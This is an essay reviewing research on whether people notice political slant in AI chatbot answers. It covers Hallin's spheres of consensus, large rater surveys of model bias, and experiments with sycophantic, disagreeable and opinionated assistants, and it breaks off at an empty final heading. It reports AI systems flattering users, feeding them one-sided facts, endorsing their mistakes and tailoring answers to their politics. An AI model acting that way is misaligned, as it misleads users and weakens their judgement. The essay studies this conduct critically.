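*The Uncensored War*, press scholar Daniel Hallin's 1986 book on coverage of the Vietnam War, describes how journalists divide subjects into three spheres. Jay Rosen summarises the scheme in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009). The sphere of legitimate controversy covers elections, legislative debates and other recognised disputes, and here journalists try to be balanced. The sphere of consensus contains whatever they assume everyone accepts, and they feel no need to stay neutral about it or to quote an opponent. The sphere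 of deviance contains views that they and the political mainstream consider unworthy of a hearing, which journalists leave out or present as unacceptable. Hallin said in an interview for Oxford Research Group's *The Media and War* (2018) that early in the Vietnam War, opposition to it was treated as treasonous.

One-sidedness inside the sphere of consensus is hard to notice because people usually detect slant by recognising that something has been left out. A reader who knows the arguments against a rent cap can see that an answer has skipped them, but readers in a community that recognises no opposing case will not notice that one is missing. The Reuters Institute's *The relevance of impartial news in a polarised world*, a 2021 study of engaged news users, found that they worried more about viewpoints being silenced than about extreme ones getting exposure, but people can object only to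 the silencing of viewpoints they have heard of.

Hallin was describing journalists, so applying his scheme to readers extends it. Rosen makes the untested observation that people whose basic views fall outside the consensus will find the press "not just as biased but savagely so". The scheme also can't be used to judge whether a consensus is correct. A report on a measles outbreak that quotes only people who want to stop it is one-sided, but no sensible reader would object.

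The boundaries between the spheres differ from place to place and change over time. According to MediaSmarts' *The Hidden News*, a Canadian teaching resource, support for the death penalty falls mostly in the sphere of deviance in Canada and in the sphere of legitimate controversy in the United States. Marriage equality moved through all three spheres in Canadian news within a few decades. An AI answer about murder sentences that left out execution might therefore seem complete to a reader in Toronto and oddly selective to one in Texas.

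People also misjudge what most of their community thinks. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Students who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would also agree, while those who refused estimated that only 33% would agree. This tendency to overestimate how many people share one's choices and opinions is called the false consensus effect. The psychologist Robyn Dawes later pointed out that part of it is reasonable, since a person's own choice is some evidence of what similar people would choose.

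Because of the false consensus effect, a supporter of the rent cap may believe that nearly everyone supports it and treat the question as settled, even in an evenly split city. Her own belief has then shaped what she thinks the norm is. In pluralistic ignorance, private doubters make the opposite mistake and underestimate how many people share their doubts. Researchers therefore have to ask people what they think others believe, because they cannot infer it from people's own opinions or from an opinion poll.

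### Evidence that separates norms from beliefs

The dissenting tenant's case suggests a good test. In the simplified example, a reader who thinks L is 20% likely to be true gives a source that reports L a 29% chance of being good, whatever her friends think. If the tenant is that sceptical about the cap but finds a favourable answer unremarkable, her group's norms are affecting her judgement in a way that her beliefs don't explain. Her replies would have to be anonymous, since she might notice the slant and keep quiet.

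Studies of slant rarely recruit such people, and direct evidence on norms is thin. The closest studies vary which group people have in mind or who seems to be speaking. Scott Reid's 2012 experiments drew on self-categorisation theory, which holds that in some situations people think of themselves as group members rather than individuals, and then judge a message partly by whether it comes from their own side. Reid found that partisanship was more closely tied to seeing coverage as hostile when the situation brought party identity to mind.

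Mentioning political parties in a questionnaire presumably does not change people's opinions, so this result is hard to explain by belief alone. But like Reid's experiment with labelled attacks on the Democrats, it does not isolate the effect of a norm, here because thinking about one's party may bring to mind its arguments as well as its standards.

Hartmann and Tanis (2013), in *Examining the Hostile Media Effect as an Intergroup Phenomenon*, gave an identical newspaper article to people on both sides of the abortion debate. In two studies, participants saw it as biased against their view only if they identified more strongly with their group and thought it had lower status in society than the other. Being pro-choice or pro-life was therefore not enough to make people see bias. Hubeny and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between group identification and how readily partisans accepted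 headlines that suited them. The tasks differ, and people may take an unfair article about their group more personally than a false headline. Strong identifiers may also hold stronger opinions, in which case their beliefs could help explain why they saw bias.

Researchers can use online comments to change what readers think other people believe. In a 2012 experiment, Eun-Ju Lee found that people highly involved in an issue thought a news article leaned further against them after they read comments that disagreed with them. *Hostile Media Perception in the Age of Social Media* describes a series of experiments on arming teachers, in which comments seemed to come from either the reader's own group or the opposing one. Comments from the opposing group generally made the coverage seem more hostile, but the difference was not statistically significant in every study. These effects may occur simply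 because hostile comments annoy people, and none of the researchers told readers what their own group regards as beyond dispute.

In 2003, Geoffrey Cohen studied how party endorsements affect support for a policy, though not perceptions of slant. He showed liberal and conservative students a generous or a strict welfare programme and told some of them which party backed it. Students tended to favour whatever they were told their own party supported, even when the programme ran against their usual views, but they attributed their opinions mainly to its content. If a group's position can change how people evaluate a policy without their realising it, it could plausibly also change how they evaluate an AI answer about that policy.

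Comparisons between countries have revealed little about this question. Reuters Institute's *Can public demand for impartial news survive platforms and polarisation?* reports a 2026 survey in which 45% of people across 48 markets preferred news from sources without a particular point of view, and 22% preferred sources that shared their own. In seven markets, the largest group preferred sources that shared their view. The share of people who wanted impartial news for themselves was almost perfectly correlated with the share who thought others should mainly get it. The Institute takes this as a sign that impartiality is a social norm. Readers in a country where openly partisan news is normal might be slower to remark on a one-sided answer, or quicker to assume that every answer has a side. The survey cannot show which, because it asked only what people prefer.

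A stronger comparison would show the same answers about sentencing to Canadians and Americans who hold the same opinion of the death penalty. They would share a belief but live under different norms, although the two countries also differ in many other ways. Researchers could avoid that problem by changing what randomly chosen people think the norm is. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck showed in research published in 2017 that this perception can be changed. A favourable Supreme Court ruling on same-sex marriage, or being led to expect one, changed how much public support Americans thought same-sex marriage had, but not their own opinions of it. Few studies appear to combine such a change with slanted and neutral versions of the same text.

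## How Americans rated the slant of 24 language models

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the survey behind the Polarization Research Lab's dashboard. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and 10,007 raters each made about 18 assessments.

Earlier tests had often given models political quizzes, which few real users do. The three researchers wanted questions people might plausibly ask, so they also invited respondents to suggest some and added a number of these to the study. The topics included transgender rights, school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Democrats and Republicans judged the same pool of answers, so differences between their ratings come from the raters, not from how each side words its questions.

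### From pairs of answers to a slant score

Raters compared two anonymised answers to the same question. Grimmer said in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they chose the more biased answer, or said that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias.

In a simplified version of the scoring, an answer gets −1 from each rater who says it leans towards the Democrats, +1 from each who says it leans towards the Republicans, and 0 from each who sees no slant. The answer's slant score is the average of these marks, and the model's score is the average across topics. If 30 of 100 raters say an answer leans Democratic, 13 say it leans Republican and 57 see no slant, it scores −0.17. It would also score −0.17 if 17 raters said it leaned Democratic and the other 83 saw no slant. The average shows the overall direction of the raters' opinions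 but can hide disagreement among them, and a model can have a clear leftward score even if most ratings are 0.

Fox Business reports an average slant rating of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3, which raters saw as leaning Democratic on 27 topics and as unslanted on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02. Raters thought it leaned Democratic on six topics, Republican on three and neither way on 21.

When raters compare answers in pairs, an answer that leans slightly left may seem fair next to a strongly left-leaning one but partisan next to a conservative one. Averaging over many pairings makes the comparison between models fairer. The options "both" and "neither" also help, because raters don't have to pick one answer as more biased when they think the two are equally good or bad.

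### What Democrats and Republicans saw

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans thought that nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a leftward slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Republicans also thought the slant was stronger. Across all raters, OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, although the company's owner, Elon Musk, promotes them as unbiased. Ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

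At a Hoover Institution conference in March 2025, Westwood called political neutrality "a moving target" and showed that perceptions of a model's slant varied with both the user's ideology and the topic.

Democrats and Republicans perceived slant in the same direction. This is the best evidence so far against the strong form of the claim, because many Democrats said the answers favoured their own side. The two groups still differed in how much slant they perceived, which supports the weak form and resembles the relative hostile media effect in news.

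This evidence counts less against the claim that an audience's norms affect whether it notices slant. Every rater was American, and Americans of both parties know which positions their country associates with Democrats, so a shared national norm could explain why they agreed. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a 2026 essay on a later test, points out that conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept forms of public healthcare that Americans regard as left-wing. British or Canadian raters might see nothing partisan in an answer that American Democrats and Republicans both place on the left. A survey of one country cannot rule this out, however large it is.

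Sorting raters by party also does not separate their beliefs from their norms. Ratings from Democrats who support the death penalty would be more informative here than the average Democrat's ratings.

### Telling the models to be neutral

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance and had people rate the new answers. Perceived slant fell, particularly among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

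Republicans' ratings of slant fell with the instruction, which suggests that they were responding at least partly to the text and were not simply quicker to call an AI left-wing. If they had been applying the label to everything, the instruction would have made little difference.

It does not show that Republicans were better than Democrats at telling slanted answers from neutral ones. Suppose the share of people calling answers slanted falls from 69% to 31% in one group when the models are told to be neutral, and from 31% to 7% in another. The first drop is much larger, but both correspond to a sensitivity (d') of about 1, because the second group is less inclined to call any answer slanted. A proper comparison of the parties would also need neutral answers that someone has checked for balance, since a model told to be neutral may still give slanted ones.

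The neutral answers used more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and they could also differ in substance. In Harrison's example, a Google model acknowledged uncertainty about the death penalty, gave strong arguments on both sides and concluded that the country had no consensus. Raters may have been reacting to the extra arguments, the cautious tone or both. If tone alone can reduce perceived slant, a developer could make a one-sided answer seem fair just by adding cautious phrases.

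Neutral wording may also favour existing arrangements, which Harrison describes as a kind of slant. If an answer treats current law as the sensible starting point, people whose community takes that law for granted would find the slant especially hard to notice.

### Rating answers side by side and reading one alone

One answer that raters placed on the left came from a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The answer was that the United States should abolish the death penalty because executions allow no second chance, and that abolition would promote fairness. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Someone reading it next to an answer that covers both can see what is missing, but a user who reads it alone has to think of those arguments unprompted, which is hardest for people who rarely hear them.

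The raters were also looking for slant, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about the death penalty is usually focused on the issue itself. Even when users react to an answer, companies may not learn why. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told Fox Business that "like" buttons are a cruder tool than asking about slant, because users could dislike an answer for many other reasons.

Unlike the raters, ordinary users also know which company made their chatbot. People judge a news report differently when its label changes, so a chatbot's reputation probably affects how users judge its answers too. A conservative who chose xAI's Grok because Musk calls it truthful might overlook a leftward slant that they would notice in an unlabelled answer.

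In preliminary results, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that personalising ChatGPT's answers by turning on its memory moved them towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. In the days before the 2026 US midterm elections, researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two AI judges scored the answers for partisan slant. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation.

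The shift is very small, and few users would likely notice it. But it makes answers slightly more agreeable to each user, and people tend to find agreeable answers fair. Ratings of one default answer could therefore overstate how much slant people notice in their own chatbots, and the side-by-side comparison could add to the overstatement.

### When accurate answers seem slanted

Hall told Harrison that an answer users find neutral may be factually wrong, and that a correct one may not seem neutral. He suggested that even a matter-of-fact tone might seem biased. The team planned to test topics where the facts are clear.

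Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this problem explains their main result, because most of their topics involved trade-offs between values that facts cannot settle, and members of both parties saw slant in the answers. Their argument is stronger for the death penalty, where people may agree on the facts and still disagree about what justice requires, than for tariffs, which were also on the list. An answer that reported evidence that tariffs do economic harm could seem left-leaning because the Republican Party now favours tariffs. Some of the slant that raters saw may therefore reflect a disagreement between a party and the evidence, but it is impossible to tell how much from the scores.

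### People who think an AI shares their politics

In *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, Messer (2025) examined what people do after they judge an AI system's politics, which a survey of perceived slant does not show. Messer ran three experiments with 513 people, using politically biased text and images. Participants who thought the bias matched their own politics were more willing to accept and rely on AI. They were more likely to let it use sensitive functions on their phones, and to endorse its use for approving loans and moderating social media.

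Messer attributes this trust to people treating AI as a social actor and taking its agreement with them as a sign of objectivity. This fits the economic models in which readers reasonably trust a source that says what they already think is true, but people also trusted the AI with tasks for which its political content was poor evidence of ability. An AI system's opinion about immigration, for example, is little help in judging whether it can assess a loan application.

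These participants recognised that the content was close to their own politics, yet they took this as a reason to think the AI was objective. Researchers who asked them only about bias would presumably conclude that some of them had missed a lean they had seen. The causal claim is less certain because the finding concerns perceived alignment, and people who already trusted AI may have been readier to believe that it shared their views.

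Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found a seemingly opposite preference. In a later essay, *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers scored as unslanted much higher in quality than answers slanted towards either party. Members of each party did rate answers slanted their own way more highly than members of the other party did. The two findings are compatible if people want objective answers and tend to think that answers they agree with are objective. If people who like an answer are also less inclined to call it slanted, quality ratings cannot show whether they value balance or simply favour answers they agree with.

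### Newer models

Hall's essay also updates the ratings with models released by late summer 2025. Respondents again thought all the major models except Gemini leaned noticeably left, but Grok had moved into first place. Republicans saw the most leftward slant, while Democrats saw it in three of the five models the essay compares by party. As in the earlier ratings, the two parties saw slant in the same direction but differed on how much, though the same research team produced both sets of ratings.

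In 2026 The Washington Post tested six newer models by classifying the arguments in their answers. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

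These percentages depend heavily on how the Post prompted the models. It told them to use no more than 30 words and to write at a 9th-grade level, which leaves little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* got similar results with the same instructions, then removed those instructions in stages.

| Test conditions | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
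|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row keeps only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. One excluded question asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The Post scored a plain "no" as one-sided, but most Americans of either party would not consider that answer slanted. Excluding such questions cut GPT-5.5's figure by more than half, so even a measure of slant in the text depends on a judgment about which subjects a community still disputes.

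Answers that presented both sides could still favor the left. AI judges rescored GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions and found at least some preference for the left in 72.6%, but only 21.1% failed to treat right-leaning arguments substantively. They found some preference for the left in 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's answers, and all of those left-leaning answers gave right-leaning views serious consideration.

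Readers can easily recognise a 30-word answer with one argument as one-sided, but it is much harder to object to a longer answer that sets out both cases and mildly favours one. Readers who already favour that side may think the answer reached a fair conclusion. The Post and its critic measured slant in the text but did not ask Democrats and Republicans to rate it, so their figures do not show how many people in either party would notice it.

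## Chatbots that agree with the user and chatbots that disagree

Experiments on news bias usually show one report to people with different beliefs. With chatbots, researchers can instead randomly assign similar people to a chatbot that either supports or disputes what each person already thinks, then ask them how biased it was. Most of this work concerns sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user.

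### Political conversations with agreeing and disagreeing chatbots

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with an unprompted chatbot, which had no special instructions, another with a sycophantic chatbot, instructed to validate and affirm their views, and a third with a disagreeable chatbot, instructed to question their views and open them up to others. A control group discussed owning dogs and cats with the chatbot. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

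The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using the newer GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Each sample had similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

People viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This is the most direct evidence so far that agreement makes slant harder to notice. In the news studies, people who agreed with a report may also have differed from those who disagreed in their knowledge or their distrust of the press. Here people were randomly assigned to chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them, so such differences cannot explain the result.

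But the two groups saw different text. A chatbot that keeps questioning someone's opinion may sound more combative than one that affirms it, so participants may have been rating its tone as well as its slant. Researchers could check this by giving supporters and opponents of gun control the same transcript of a sycophantic conversation. If supporters found it fair and opponents found it biased, tone could not fully explain the difference in ratings.

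Researchers could also use this design to separate beliefs from norms, because the sycophantic chatbot agreed with each participant's own opinion, whatever their party's position. They could check whether people who disagree with their party, such as Republicans who favour gun control, also found it unbiased, though a sample of this size may include few of them.

### What moved people's attitudes

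An attitude is more extreme the further it is from neutral. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, gives the main figures.

| Experiment | Chatbot | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sycophantic | Pets chatbot | Extremity up 2.68 percentage points, certainty up 4.04 |
| First | Disagreeable | Pets chatbot | Extremity down 2.28 percentage points |
| First | Unprompted | Pets chatbot | No significant rise in extremity |
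| Third | Sycophantic, with facts | Disagreeable, with facts | More extreme attitudes |
| Third | Sycophantic, without facts | Disagreeable, without facts | No difference in extremity |

Iyer names the pets group as the comparison only for the disagreeable chatbot, but it is also the natural comparison for the first experiment's other results. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) summarises the findings more cautiously than Rathje and colleagues do, saying that the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots "sometimes" shifted attitudes. The third experiment supports that wording, since its chatbots had different effects only when they supplied facts. It also mainly compared two chatbots that pushed in opposite directions, so the gap could come from one group becoming more extreme, the other becoming less extreme, or both.

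A sycophantic chatbot validates the user and tends to mention only the facts that support the user's side. To separate the effects of these two behaviors, Rathje and colleagues used two versions of each chatbot in the third experiment. The sycophantic chatbot either gave supporting facts or only validated the participant, and the disagreeable chatbot either argued with facts or disagreed without them. The one-sided facts drove the changes in how extreme and certain participants' views were, while validation drove how much participants enjoyed the conversation.

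This affects whether users notice slant, because praise is much easier to spot than a missing fact. A user on guard against flattery would watch for the praise, which made the conversation pleasant but did little to change her opinions. Even when a reply leaves facts out, the ones it includes could all be true, as they were in the answer about the rent cap.

The first experiment also shows that noticing a slant may do little to protect people from it. Participants thought the disagreeable chatbot was highly biased, yet on average their attitudes moved towards the middle, by nearly as much as the sycophantic chatbot moved other participants away from the middle. The people who moved may mostly have been those who saw less bias, which can't be determined from averages. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply dismiss a chatbot once they think it is biased.

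### Seeing agreement and seeing bias

People can tell when a chatbot is being sycophantic, at least in other people's conversations. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues developed an eight-item questionnaire on, for example, whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, questioned the user's assumptions or flattered excessively. In their second study, 291 people each read one conversation on a moral or personal topic. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them.

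Readers rated the sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than the challenging ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen rating of a sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of a challenging chatbot about 95% of the time. That is a very large effect for psychology, but the task was easy because one of the items asks whether the chatbot disagreed with the user, and the challenging chatbots had been told to disagree.

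The conversations in this study came from Rathje, and people can recognise that his chatbots are sycophantic and still rate them "unbiased", because agreement and bias are judged differently. A reader can see agreement by comparing what the chatbot says with what the user says, but to see bias she has to compare it with a fair answer, which she must work out for herself. If she thinks the evidence favours gun control, she will think a chatbot that says so is right, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's readers would.

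A user also sees only her own conversation. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer or it just seems that way. The chatbot will probably agree that they are, and it will probably also agree if someone asks whether films are getting shorter. Each answer looks normal by itself, so only a person who saw both would realise that the answer depended on how the question was put. Auditors who test a model from a single account have the same difficulty if the model adapts its answers to them.

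If the user knew that the chatbot agrees with everybody, its agreement should not change her confidence in her view. Agreement is evidence that she is right only if the chatbot would have been less likely to agree had she been wrong, and this chatbot would have agreed either way. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became 4.04 points more certain, which suggests that they did treat its agreement as evidence, although the facts it gave them may have justified some of the increase.

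A person can sincerely report both that a chatbot supported her view and that it was unbiased. Researchers who want to know whether she noticed the sycophancy might do better to ask her whether the chatbot would have said the same thing to someone with the opposite opinion.

Agreement does not seem to put people off much. Rehani and colleagues found that readers viewed chatbots less favourably when they seemed obsequious and more favourably when they seemed excited to talk, but uncritical agreement had no clear association with how favourably readers viewed them. Readers also tended to see the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic, which may be one reason someone would describe an agreeable chatbot as understanding rather than slanted.

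### When even the agreement goes unseen

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with little experience of machine learning to repair two prediction programs, each containing four planted errors. Every student used both a highly sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed their mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and a less sycophantic one, which corrected them. The two chatbots were designed to behave alike when a student's message contained no mistaken idea.

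With the sycophantic chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, relied more often on unhelpful advice and did significantly worse at the task. Yet 71% said they noticed no difference between the two chatbots, and the students rated both as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

Students could have missed or explained away the difference for several reasons. The less sycophantic chatbot was still polite and, like the other, could open with praise. One sample reply begins "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions". The students were also novices, so they could not easily tell when a chatbot had endorsed a wrong idea. And since they worked on a different program with each chatbot, they could blame a poor result on a harder program.

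The 71% is only 17 of 24 students, and the slant was towards their own technical mistakes, not a political side. But the experiment shows that the large difference Rehani and colleagues found depends on comparison with an openly challenging chatbot. Many people may see no difference when the alternative is a courteous chatbot that mostly agrees and occasionally corrects, which is closer to the choice between real products.

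### Advice about personal conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe three experiments on personal advice with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as someone whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that sided with that person or with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified or as unjustified.

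People who received the sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale in the live conversations and 1.5 to two points in the imagined disputes. They were less willing to apologise or make amends. They trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and rated its replies as better.

An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), covers 1,604 of these people and reports what they wrote about the AI in their own words. They described it as objective, fair or unbiased in 7% of responses about the sycophantic AI and 8% of responses about the other AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant praised the "helpful guidance free from bias".

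These figures do not show the large gap that Rathje and colleagues found, but the methods differ. Rathje and colleagues asked about bias directly. Cheng and colleagues counted remarks that participants happened to make, and more than 90% made none, so what those participants thought is unknown. The subject may also matter. People who ask for advice about a quarrel often want an outsider's opinion, so criticism can sound honest to them, whereas a chatbot that criticises someone's view of abortion sounds like a political opponent.

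The equal percentages still suggest that the slant went unnoticed. In the live conversations, one chatbot had instructions to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had the opposite instructions. If participants had noticed how one-sided the chatbots were, few would have called either objective. The evidence from the imagined disputes is less clear, because the critical reply there matched most people's verdict and was arguably objective.

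In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also asked 801 people how objective the adviser was. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser more objective. This fits the idea that noticing slant protects people, but the causation could run the other way, since people have a reason to think well of an adviser who has just persuaded them that they were right.

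The same experiment suggests that general distrust of AI may not protect people from the influence of sycophantic replies. Half the participants were told that an AI had written the reply and half that a person had, although an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the sycophantic replies influenced the two groups.

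These experiments also depend on a community norm in a way the political ones do not. For the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues used the forum's verdicts to decide when support for the user was excessive, and they say those verdicts may reflect the norms of a particular population. People in a community with stricter ideas about duties to relatives might judge the same family quarrel differently and so disagree about which reply is sycophantic. Participants did not know the verdicts, so telling half of them would be a simple way to test whether knowing a norm makes people more likely to notice an answer that departs from it.

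### Is it a mistake to call a disagreeing chatbot biased?

Rathje and colleagues describe people as blind to sycophantic AI. Participants were correct to call the disagreeable chatbot biased (a hit, in signal detection terms), because it had instructions to challenge whatever the participant believed and so tilted consistently against the user. But they missed the tilt of the sycophantic chatbot, which had the opposite instructions.

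People usually know the arguments for their own side, so a chatbot that argues the other side may leave them better informed than a balanced one would, even though its text is one-sided. This is a good reason to use such a chatbot, but it doesn't make the participants' description of it false. One chatbot may also have been more slanted than the other, which would partly justify the unequal ratings.

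Ratings of a balanced chatbot on the same topic would show what kind of mistake people are making. In an invented example, 15% of people call the agreeing chatbot biased and 75% call the disagreeing one biased. The table shows how well people can tell each of these chatbots from the balanced one (d'), depending on what percentage call the balanced one biased.

| Share who call the balanced chatbot biased | d' for the agreeing chatbot | d' for the disagreeing chatbot |
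|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 1.71 |
| 45% | −0.91 | 0.80 |

If the figure for the balanced chatbot is 15%, people notice slant against them but not slant in their favour. If it is 45%, the negative number means that they find the agreeing chatbot less biased than the balanced one, as if they were judging every chatbot by its distance from their own opinion. That would be the hostile media effect in a conversation, and reminding people to look out for bias might only make them more suspicious of the balanced chatbot.

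The pets chatbot cannot provide this figure because it took no side that anyone could complain about. The unprompted chatbot is a better candidate, but Americans of both parties tended to see OpenAI's models as leaning left, so it was not clearly balanced. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has a more suitable design. Its neutral chatbot presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing with the user. Two of its studies also include a chatbot that challenges the user, because affirmation and challenge may have separate effects.

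Users may not see a neutral chatbot as neutral. Cheng and colleagues left one out of their experiments because people often took "neutral" replies as implied approval. Someone who describes how she treated her sister and hears no objection may reasonably conclude that the chatbot saw nothing wrong. In politics, however, people with strong views often take a balanced reply as opposition. The right neutral control therefore depends on the topic, and researchers would have to test how people interpret it before using it.

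### What ordinary chatbots did to people's choices

Most of these experiments compare a sycophantic chatbot with one that disagrees with the user, so they reveal little about how consulting an ordinary chatbot differs from deciding alone. Conlon and Schwardmann made that comparison with 1,500 people. Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest, how much money to give to someone else or how far to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided without help or first talked to an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.

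The ordinary chatbot was slanted towards the user, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the participants' opening messages to 54 other models and found that this level of sycophancy was typical.

The study measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no conversation. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it less, but did not significantly widen it. So sycophancy had an effect, but something else in the conversations outweighed it.

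That was probably information, since people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot were more accurate on questions with correct answers. Someone leaning one way has usually thought of some reasons for it already, so she may learn more from the five arguments against than from the eight in favour. An answer slanted towards a user's view can therefore still move her away from it, and failing to notice this kind of slant may do her no harm.

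The ordinary chatbot made choices less polarised by pulling people back from their first leanings, and the more sycophantic chatbot did so less. Of 249 researchers in the social and computer sciences, 82.3% had predicted that the ordinary chatbot would polarise choices, and only 2.4% had predicted both results. Many of those who did expect less polarisation seem to have thought that sycophancy would backfire, perhaps because people would see through it and reconsider.

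Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots, but their participants were comparing them with disagreeable ones. People may like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots give them, and dislike much more or much less. People who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI tools changed their choices about as much as everyone else, so knowing about the problem in general made no clear difference.

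These results may not carry over to political opinions. Few people have spent much time debating how to divide money in an experiment, so a chatbot can easily mention something they had not considered. They have already heard most of the arguments about gun control, which may be why the unprompted GPT-4o had no significant effect on extremity in Rathje and colleagues' first experiment. A chatbot that selects facts to suit the user can offer more new information on that topic, because even committed people do not know all the evidence for their own side.

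## Writing assistants with a built-in opinion

Autocomplete tools, such as those in Gmail and Google Docs, add words to the user's own sentence, whereas a chatbot's reply is plainly someone else's text. Each suggestion is short and easy to ignore, so a writer may not think of it as an argument.

### An assistant with a view on social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. They could accept the suggestion word by word or keep typing. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group and bad for society when helping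 another. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported the intended side.

People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in a given sentence that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Opinions shifted less than the writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations.

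Some people probably accepted suggestions to finish quickly, since the effect on the text was nearly twice as large among those who took under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers still followed the assistant's slant to some extent.

Jakesch and colleagues then asked how much people agreed with two statements: "The writing assistant's suggestions were reasonable and balanced" and "The writing assistant inspired or changed my thinking and argument".

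| Answer | Assistant agreed with the writer | Assistant disagreed with the writer |
|---|---|---|
| The suggestions were not reasonable and balanced | 10% | 30% |
| The assistant inspired or changed my argument | 34% | about 20% |

Writers who disagreed with the assistant's opinion were three times as likely to object, yet more than half of them still called the suggestions balanced. The study had no neutral assistant, so it is unknown how often writers would have objected to suggestions with no slant. Those who disagreed may have been more willing to object in general.

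The split by opinion is also imperfect. The researchers did not want people to commit to an opinion before writing, so they asked afterwards what people had thought beforehand. Someone the assistant persuaded without their noticing might remember having agreed with it all along. Counting such people as aligned would make the gap between 10% and 30% look larger than it was.

Both statements also combine two ideas. A writer might find the suggestions reasonable but not balanced, and might say that an assistant "inspired" her as a compliment. Such compliments could explain why aligned writers reported more influence even though they saw less slant. They also accepted more of the suggestions, so they had more influence to report.

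### Opinions measured weeks earlier

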